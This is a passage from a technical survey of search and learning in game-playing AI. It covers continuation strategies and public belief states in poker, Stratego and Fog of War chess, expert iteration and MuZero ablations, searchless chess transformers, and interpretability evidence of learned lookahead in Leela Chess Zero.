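The table cards and the bets are the same in both cases. The value of the position depends on how often the opponent would have bet with each possible hand, including hands the opponent doesn't hold. The best betting frequencies depend in turn on how often the player calls. A program therefore can't solve the part of the tree after the bet separately from the rest.

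### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows the problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The first player chooses secretly, then the second player chooses. The table shows the first player's points.

| First player's move | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
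|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If the first player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average result is p − 2s against Rock, 2s − r against Paper and 2r − 2p against Scissors. Weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, these results always add up to 0, so the worst of them can't be above 0. It equals 0 only when all three do, which requires r = p = 2s, giving probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

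The game is symmetric, so the same probabilities are best for the second player. The two policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing their policy while the other keeps theirs.

A one-step lookahead replaces everything after the first move with its equilibrium value. Against the equilibrium mix of 0.4/0.4/0.2, Rock earns 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0. Paper and Scissors also earn 0, so the leaf values give no basis for preferring 0.4/0.4/0.2 to playing Rock every time. But an opponent who expects Rock will play Paper and win a point each time. The leaf values are correct only while the second player plays 0.4/0.4/0.2.

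### Letting the opponent choose at the leaf

To remedy this, Brown and colleagues propose giving each leaf several values, one for each policy, or *continuation strategy*, that the opponent might follow from there. At the edge of the search, the opponent picks one of these strategies, but must pick the same one at all leaves the opponent cannot tell apart.

In the example, the continuations are Rock, Paper and Scissors, so the leaf values are the nine numbers in the table. The search finds the probabilities 0.4/0.4/0.2. If the search let the opponent pick separately at each leaf, the opponent would always answer Rock with Paper and Paper with Scissors, as if it had seen the first move.

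Brown and colleagues proved that with enough continuations, and exact values for them, the solution is part of an equilibrium of the whole game. Poker could require an astronomical number of continuations, but they used ten on the first betting round and four on the second. Their program, Modicum, starts from a precomputed *blueprint*, a rough equilibrium for the whole game. On the second round, the opponent can follow the blueprint or a version of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. The fold version, for example, multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales the rest. A few continuations can represent many opponent policies because the opponent chooses separately in each situation it can tell apart, so ten continuations in 100 such situations make 10¹⁰⁰ combined policies.

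Modicum plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and can bet any amount. The table shows its results against two earlier champion programs, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
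| Search, one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search, several values per leaf | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Search with a single value per leaf did much better than no search against Baby Tartanian8, so a theoretically flawed leaf value can still be useful. However, Baby Tartanian8 plays from a fixed table and doesn't look for its opponent's weaknesses. Brown and colleagues also calculated how much a perfect opponent could win in a smaller form of poker after a bet whose size was not in the blueprint. With one value per leaf, the search did worse than treating the bet as a size that was in the blueprint. With 16 values, it did almost as well as a strategy computed with that bet included.

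*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) extended the method to six players. Its program, Pluribus, played better than top professionals. Pluribus lets every player, including itself, choose a continuation at the leaf. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* lists four choices, the blueprint and the same three biased versions, although a Carnegie Mellon University release gives the number as five. During play, Pluribus needed only two processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. It is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, as its developers at Facebook AI acknowledge, so the evidence for its strength is its record against people.

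### Values for public belief states

The other remedy keeps one value per leaf but redefines a state. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain it with a simple card game in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). Each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise.

In an imagined version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they are to take each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action from the probabilities announced for the player's real card. Everyone can then update the probability of each card by Bayes' rule. In the poker example, a bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 75% if the announced policy was to bet every strong hand and a third of the weak ones, but leaves it at 50% if the policy was to bet every hand.

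Neither player in the referee's game has private information, but the game is strategically the same as the original as long as both players know each other's policies. A state, called a *public belief state*, consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card and player. An action is a set of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and move.

In rock-paper-scissors, the belief state after the first move is simply (r, p, s), and its value to the first player is

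V(r, p, s) = min( p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p )

Playing Rock every time has a value of −1, playing each move a third of the time has a value of −1/3, and playing Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a value of 0. One step of lookahead now finds the equilibrium, because it compares whole policies instead of single moves.

A value network for poker needs as input the probability that each player holds each possible hand. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the public history alone doesn't determine a value, and that a network given the player's actual card would be using information the opponent doesn't have. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so the network takes in more than 2,000 numbers and returns a value for each hand.

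The search improves a policy step by step because it can't list every possible set of probabilities. The usual method is *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR). After each iteration, CFR calculates how much more each action would have earned with each hand than the current policy, and gives more probability to the actions that would have earned more. The average of these policies approaches an equilibrium. But each policy change alters the beliefs at the leaves, so the network has to score them again, about 500 times in a typical poker search. Continuation strategies require only one calculation per leaf.

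### From DeepStack to Student of Games

*DeepStack* (2017) introduced the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, according to Schmid, one of the program's developers. The program searched a limited number of moves ahead and used neural networks to estimate the value of the belief states where the search stopped. In January 2017, soon after DeepStack's matches, the program Libratus beat four specialists in the two-player game. Libratus avoided having to estimate values where a search stopped early by using a precomputed strategy for the first half of each hand and then solving the rest of the hand to the end.

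DeepStack learned its values from randomly generated belief states. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, learned from the belief states that came up in its own search and self-play. In a test on a shorter form of poker, a network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the best human players, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 thousandths.

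During a real match, the program has no access to its opponent's policy and has to assume one. Even an almost exact assumption can lead to bad play. Suppose wins and losses involving Scissors count double in rock-paper-scissors, and a program playing second calculates that the first player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.4 and 0.1999. Paper is then the best reply by a tiny margin, so the program always plays Paper, and an opponent who knows this wins two points each time with Scissors. ReBeL instead stops its calculation at a random iteration and assumes the policies from that iteration. It may still play Paper with certainty in a single game, but Brown and colleagues proved that its choices average out to an approximate equilibrium if the value network is accurate.

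In a game with nothing hidden, a belief state is an ordinary state, so the same algorithm can also play chess. *Student of Games* (2021) demonstrated this with a program that played chess and Go strongly, beat the best openly available poker program, and beat the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive. The paper also proves that the program's play approaches perfection as computation and network capacity grow.

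An equilibrium policy is hard to exploit but doesn't try to exploit a weak opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) attributes this partly to the usual leaf values, which assume optimal play beyond the search depth.

### When the possibilities are too many to list

Belief-state methods need a probability for every private hand. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports about 2¹⁰¹ hidden possibilities at the start of a battle in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ arrangements.

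The list of possible positions grows further when a player must also consider what the opponent knows. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to. A million positions may be consistent with what a player has seen, and in each of them the opponent has another list of possible positions, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that the complete set can reach 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em (*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, 2025).

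Obscuro stores the positions it can't rule out, but samples at most a few hundred of them for each search. It drops a position from the tree if it knows the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. This can remove relevant positions, so the method isn't always sound. Obscuro then runs a version of CFR while growing the tree. The leaf values come from Stockfish, which evaluates each position as if both players could see the whole board.

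Obscuro nevertheless beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the success of Stockfish's values to the game's similarity to ordinary chess, and suggest continuation strategies as a possible improvement. Longer searches helped, but the gains shrank. Against a copy with half its time, Obscuro scored 56.4% with 1/8 of a second per move and 52.3% with 16 seconds.

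### Sampling the hidden pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, even one player's possible positions are too numerous to store. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that uses a *belief network* to guess the opponent's pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account. The network learned from self-play games, where the true pieces are recorded. Repeating the guesses gives a sample of likely arrangements without listing the others. A uniform sample would take less computation, but *MAPLE* (2026) warns that such samples are often far from the true state and mislead the search.

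For each move it considers, Ataraxos plays on from the sampled arrangements, using its policy network to choose moves for both sides. It stops each rollout after 40 plies and averages the value network's estimates. In the match described below, it used 1,000 rollouts and about 1.26 seconds per move.

It doesn't simply play the move with the highest average. It makes one small change to its policy, which also limits how far the search can depart from the network's original choice. Leaving out a second, much weaker penalty, the new probability of a move is proportional to

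π(a) × e^(Q(a)/0.02)

where π(a) is the network's probability and Q(a) is the estimated value. If two moves start at 50% each and their values differ by 0.02, their new probabilities are 73% and 27%.

The table shows how the parts of the search affect its Elo rating, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network without search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| 10 plies, 200 rollouts | 2169 (2153–2186) |
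| 40 plies, 1,000 rollouts | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Same, with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 (2108–2188) |
| Same, without the pull toward the network's policy | 1733 (1701–1761) |

Without that pull, search made the program play much worse than the network alone. The rollouts assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos's own network, and Sokota and colleagues found that an unrestrained search exploits patterns in that network's play that other opponents don't share. The one-step lookahead in rock-paper-scissors fails similarly because it assumes the second player keeps to one fixed policy. Restricting the update reduces this danger but also limits what search can gain, because search makes only one such update however long it runs.

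In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he could look for weaknesses over three weeks. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that the study appeared in the October 1, 2026 issue of *Nature*. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, chose moves without search. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

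Much of Ataraxos's strength comes from self-play training. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, its policy network beat Niemeijer without search, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, the record improved to 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, but 50 games are too few to measure the difference well. The evidence that search helps is firmer in the card game *dou dizhu*, where the version with search beat its own policy network over 10,000 deals by about nine standard errors.

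Some large games with hidden information may not need search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy network trained only on wins and losses in a real-time strategy game. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

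## Search during training and search at decision time

The Generals.io network did not use search during play or training. Many other networks can also play without search, but during training they learned from moves that a search recommended. Search at decision time improves only the next move, and the agent then discards most of what the search computed. When a network learns from search during training, the search also affects how it plays in positions that no search has examined.

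### Expert iteration

A search finds strong actions in one state but learns nothing that carries over to other states, whereas a network generalizes, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, combined the two in a loop that they named *expert iteration*. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice. Each round has four steps:

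1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. A search guided by the network finds a better policy for each position.
3. The network trains to imitate the search.
4. The improved network guides the next search, as a policy prior and sometimes also as a value function.

This is policy iteration with a search of many steps in place of one-step lookahead.

Anthony and colleagues tested the loop in Hex, a game in which players place stones on a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect two opposite sides. They began with a Monte Carlo tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. They trained one network to predict the move this search chose and another to predict the share of visits each move received. If two moves received 51% and 49% of the visits, training on the chosen move alone treats the other as an error, even though the visit shares show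 that the two are about equally good.

The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Further training on positions from its own games added 120 points. Without search, it then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated.

A new search that used this network as its prior won 97% of its games against the old search with the same number of simulations. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but the old search would have gained little from the extra time. With twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against its normal version.

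The network can then learn from the stronger search. Its progress depends on how much better the search plays and how closely the network can match it. If both always chose the same moves, the network would have nothing new to learn. In Hex, the network kept improving, and later versions playing without search comfortably beat searches from earlier in training.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

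AlphaGo Zero's developers devised the same loop independently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the quantity that training minimizes for each position. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, it is

(z − v)² − sum over a of π(a) log p(a)

where z is the game's result (+1 or −1 for the player to move), v is the network's value, p(a) is its probability for move a, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to that move.

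Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The second term is then 1.44. If training changes the network's probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the term falls to 0.84. It would reach its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

The largest version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then compared it with earlier versions of AlphaGo and with its own network without search, which played the move with the highest probability. The programs with search had five seconds per move.

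| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone had learned to play almost as well in a single pass as AlphaGo Fan did with its own networks and a large search on 176 graphics processors. But adding search to the same network raised its rating by 2,130 points. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, though that figure is too extreme to check by playing games.

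Search at decision time mattered much less in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero performed well with a single simulation, which means choosing actions with the policy network alone. They suggest that by the end of training the policy had already absorbed the benefits of search.

### Removing search from parts of MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each use of search contributed to MuZero, then one of the strongest agents with a learned model. They chose eight tasks:

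- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero;
- Minipacman, a simpler version of Ms. Pacman with computer-generated mazes;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets;
- 9×9 Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level;
- three simulated control tasks, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run or makes a humanoid stand.

MuZero uses search to compute the policy that the network imitates, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves during evaluation. The researchers tested the agent with different combinations of these uses removed. Without full search, the agent computed its learning targets by looking one step ahead and took its moves from the policy network. The table gives median scores on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

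| Search for learning targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves in evaluation | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Using search to compute learning targets added about 22 points, using it to choose moves during training added 20, and using it for both added about 44. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two uses seem to help in different ways. Better targets teach the network more about the states it visits, and better moves lead it to more useful states. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go gained more from the targets, and the other five tasks gained more from the training moves.

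Search at evaluation added only about 10 points to the median. It was crucial in Acrobot and Go but made little difference in most of the other tasks.

### How much search the training needed

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search during training, then tested the policy network without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban and 9×9 Go, but even there, trees two steps deep were enough for reasonable performance. In Minipacman, deep trees lowered the score. Shallow trees may be enough because training repeats the search many times, and each round can carry information about a reward two steps further back.

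In every task except Go, the agent also learned equally well with a simpler search that used the PUCT rule only at the root and drew all later actions from its policy. Hamrick and colleagues cite results from Hex in which careful selection deeper in the tree mattered, as it did in Go.

More simulations during training generally helped, but too many lowered the scores in many tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough to learn well. Schrittwieser and colleagues had also found that MuZero learned an effective policy in that game with six per move, fewer than the number of available actions, although it did much better with more.

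The agents trained with between 10 and 50 simulations. At evaluation, the researchers tried up to 625 on every task except Go. Search with the training settings improved the median score by 7.4 percentage points over the policy network alone. With 625 simulations, the score was 4.7 points lower than with the training settings, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated.

Replacing the model with an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points over the normal agent. The agent's score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also showed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent could not tell from the screen.

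Breadth-first search, which tries every action layer by layer and ignores the policy prior, made the agents' performance collapse even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent given five simulations, enough to try each action once, played much worse than its policy network did alone. The cause was probably the same kind of value errors that misled Hallak and colleagues' Atari agents.

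### Unfamiliar mazes and undemanding benchmarks

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search at decision time helps in situations that training did not cover, where it should be most useful. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and evaluated them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but with more, they dropped sharply. An exact simulator helped more, especially when the agent had trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes, and they also declined at 3,125 simulations. An accurate model could not make up for a policy and value function that did not suit the new mazes.

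Hamrick and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks require little planning. Search at evaluation helped strongly only in Acrobot and Go. A network trained with two-step trees did fairly well even in Sokoban, which seems to require foresight because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. In several tasks, an agent may not need a model, since it can learn from one-step targets without one.

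The results are therefore better evidence about these tasks than about planning in general. The study also covers only agents trained on one task at a time, and most of the tasks had little randomness or hidden information. Its description of MuZero is now dated, since later versions such as Gumbel MuZero changed how the search learns from small numbers of simulations.

### The exchange rate in Hex

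If a better-trained network needs less search, a designer can choose how to divide computation between the two. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 copies of them over the course of training. In the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation raised an agent's rating by about 500 Elo points.

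Jones then took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from a single node (the network alone) to 512 nodes. Training with ten times as much computation reduced the search computation needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. At that rate, an agent that needs 225 units of search per move would need 15 after ten times as much training and one after a hundred times as much.

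Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many moves the agent plays after training. Suppose the original training took as much computation as the search for a million moves. Training ten times as much takes as much additional computation as the search for nine million moves, and it saves 14/15 of the search on every later move. The extra training reduces total computation once the agent has played about 9.6 million moves.

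Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, so the rate surprised him. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network over the whole range of positions it might meet. Training therefore takes a lot of compute for any single position, but that compute is spread over all the moves the agent will play.

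Hex boards this small are easy compared with chess or Go. Jones's implementation learned perfect 9×9 play in less than three hours on one graphics processor, so a network may have little left to gain from search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes experiments by Neumann and Gros in which strength at Connect Four and Pentago grew with training computation much as it does in Hex. These experiments support Jones's result about training, but they don't show that other games have the same exchange rate between training and search.

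### Chess without search at decision time

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search-based chess engine's ability to evaluate moves a network could learn. They collected positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For each legal move in these positions, the engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

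The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million adjustable numbers. To play, it estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance, without examining any later positions. It found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data, so the network could not have memorized its moves.

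The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans often resign lost positions that a program would play on, humans and programs seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

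They also held a tournament between several programs, including the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. For the table, those networks play without search by scoring the position after each legal move, and with search by running 400 simulations.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | – |
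| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. The transformer is 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data, so it would score about 9% against it. The network's design might explain some of this gap. The Leela project's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer built for playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of similar size outperform theirs with less computation.

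The transformer has two further weaknesses. Its input is only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It can also fail to finish a won game, because Stockfish's data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three therefore scores the same as a mate in five, and the network may switch between winning plans without completing any of them.

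The version that played on Lichess had extra rules to reduce both problems. When the network rated its best five moves above 99%, Stockfish checked those ratings and, if it confirmed them, chose among the five. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects some help from a search-based engine in games that were already nearly won.

### Chess from unfamiliar starting positions

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's preferred moves, then played it against weakened versions of Stockfish in two chess variants that change the starting position or the rules. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

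The table shows ratings from a separate tournament for each variant. Each tournament's ratings average zero, so they can only be compared within a column. The Horde opponents are versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which supports unusual rules.

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 | 384 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 | 239 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 | 10 |
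| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 | −61 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 | −223 |
| Network without search | 88 | −110 | −350 |

The network was 115 points ahead of Stockfish level 2 in standard chess but 124 points behind it in Chess960. Over 99% of the network's Chess960 moves were still legal, but they were weaker choices. Stockfish searches for a good move from whatever position it faces, while the network depends on patterns from its training games.

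Most of the difference disappeared against opponents on Lichess, with ratings of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues think human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides.

This network is much weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built, partly because it learned only which move was best. In their tests, small networks trained this way solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for those that learned a value for every legal move. Most of that difference came from the value-trained networks having more training examples. A stronger network might lose less in Chess960.

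### Learning from search and learning without it

"Without search" can describe how an agent plays or how it learned. The chess transformer plays without search, but its training data took years of Stockfish's computing time. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from search. In its shorter, three-day training run, the program played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations. Both networks have learned the results of search. Whether they also look ahead internally is a separate question.

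Other agents, such as DQN and the Generals.io network, use no search at all. They learned from the rewards or results of their own play. Unlike the chess transformer's success, theirs shows that some tasks don't require search at any stage.

The source of the training data also affects how far a network can improve. Ruoss and colleagues think a network that copies a fixed version of Stockfish is unlikely to become much stronger than Stockfish. Expert iteration avoids this limit because improving the network also improves the search it learns from.

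Anthony and colleagues compared the two ways of learning in Hex. They started from the same network and continued its training with either expert iteration or REINFORCE, which makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger networks. The comparison may understate the value of search, because the starting network had already learned from it.

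Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar difference in Ms. Pacman. They trained MuZero's network by Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and removed search from both training and play. The agent learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. MuZero also searched when it played, but it performed well in Atari with its policy network alone, so most of the difference probably came from training.

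## Lookahead inside a single network

A network that picks a move in one pass may still have computed later moves. Leela Chess Zero's policy network has 15 layers, too few to run hundreds of simulations one after another as a tree search does. But each layer processes all 64 squares at once, and later layers build on the results of earlier ones. The network could compute that a knight sacrifice allows checkmate two plies later. Or it could have learned that such sacrifices usually win, without representing the checkmate. It would play the same move either way, so researchers have to examine the computation itself to tell which occurred.

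### Probes, patching and interventions

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from some of these activations, such as where a piece will move two plies later. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. But the network may not use the information, or the probe may have computed the answer itself. Researchers check for the second problem by training the same probe on a network with random weights.

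*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical positions that have different best moves. They then run it on the first position again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the second position. If the original move becomes much less likely, the replaced activations held information the network needed to choose it.

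The usual measure is the fall in the move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%.

Researchers can also intervene directly by setting a connection to zero or strengthening the activations that seem to represent a different plan. If those activations do represent a plan, the agent's later actions should change to match it.

### Leela two plies ahead

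In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used all three tools on Leela's policy network without its tree search. A slightly smaller version of this network is rated above 2600 on Lichess when it plays without search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each square. Its final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches, so Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of each future move in the lists for that move's two squares.

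They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three plies, made up of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, so the moves were hard to find.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
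- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

For patching, each puzzle also needed a slightly altered position. A program tried adding or removing a pawn, or moving another piece. It kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original move below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. The importance of such a change would probably be hard to spot using a simple rule of thumb.

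In the example, patching the altered square, h6, had the largest effect in the early layers, patching h4 in the middle layers, and patching g6 in the late layers. The information seems to pass from the altered square to the square of White's second move, and then to the square of the first. The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square of the third ply lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the other 61 squares, which averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

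They also found a connection that carries this information. Each layer of the network has 24 *attention heads*, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much one square takes in from another. In one head of layer 12, the weight from the third-ply square to the first-ply square was the head's largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

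Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If White's second move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. In puzzles with lines longer than three plies, they blocked information from flowing out of the third-ply square through the heads for the piece that would arrive there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

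A probe predicted the square of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a random network. The probe's input included the square of Leela's first move, which made the prediction easier. The choice of puzzles also helped, since Leela solves them all and each has one clear line.

Jenner and colleagues present this as proof that a network can learn to look ahead, but they do not claim that Leela does so in every position. They do not have an exact description of the algorithm. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a search would.

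Two details limit the result further. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were much weaker when the reply went to a different square. Patching the square the reply moves to had little effect, although a minimax search depends on replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

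Leela's developers trained this network to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so training favoured any internal computation that reproduced those results. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess transformer, which is about as strong as this network, may also have learned to look ahead.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies, which are the player's third and fourth moves. Patching the square of the fifth ply changed the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the square of the seventh ply had a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven plies is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

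How much a future square mattered depended on which squares the surrounding moves used. In the table, A, B and C are different squares.

| Squares of three successive plies | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
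| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The order was the same whether the last of the three was the third or the fifth ply, and roughly the same when it was the seventh. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth ply to the first in some puzzles. This suggests the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The mechanism is not fully general, though, because this head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

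To test whether Leela considers alternative lines, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how each line would continue. The four squares of the player's moves had to be different, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Only about 600 puzzles qualified. Patching the third-ply square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

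Cruz interprets this as evidence that the network considers several lines. Part of the effect is automatic, however, because move probabilities add up to 1, so patching that makes one move less likely also raises the combined probability of the others. The result is good evidence that the network represents the continuations of both moves, but it doesn't show that the network gives each line a value and compares them, as minimax does.

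### Correlates of good moves

A probe can predict a future move without the network having planned it. If a rook can already reach h4 and the enemy king is exposed on that file, h4 is a likely square for a later move. If the network marks such squares as important, the probe could predict the move from those marks alone. The control with a random network doesn't rule this out, because random weights don't mark threats.

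Patching is stronger evidence, since it shows that the choice of first move depends on what the network has stored for h4. But it doesn't show how that information got there. The network might have followed the knight sacrifice, the capture and the rook move in order, or it might have learned from thousands of similar positions to detect rook checkmates that become possible when a pawn moves. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

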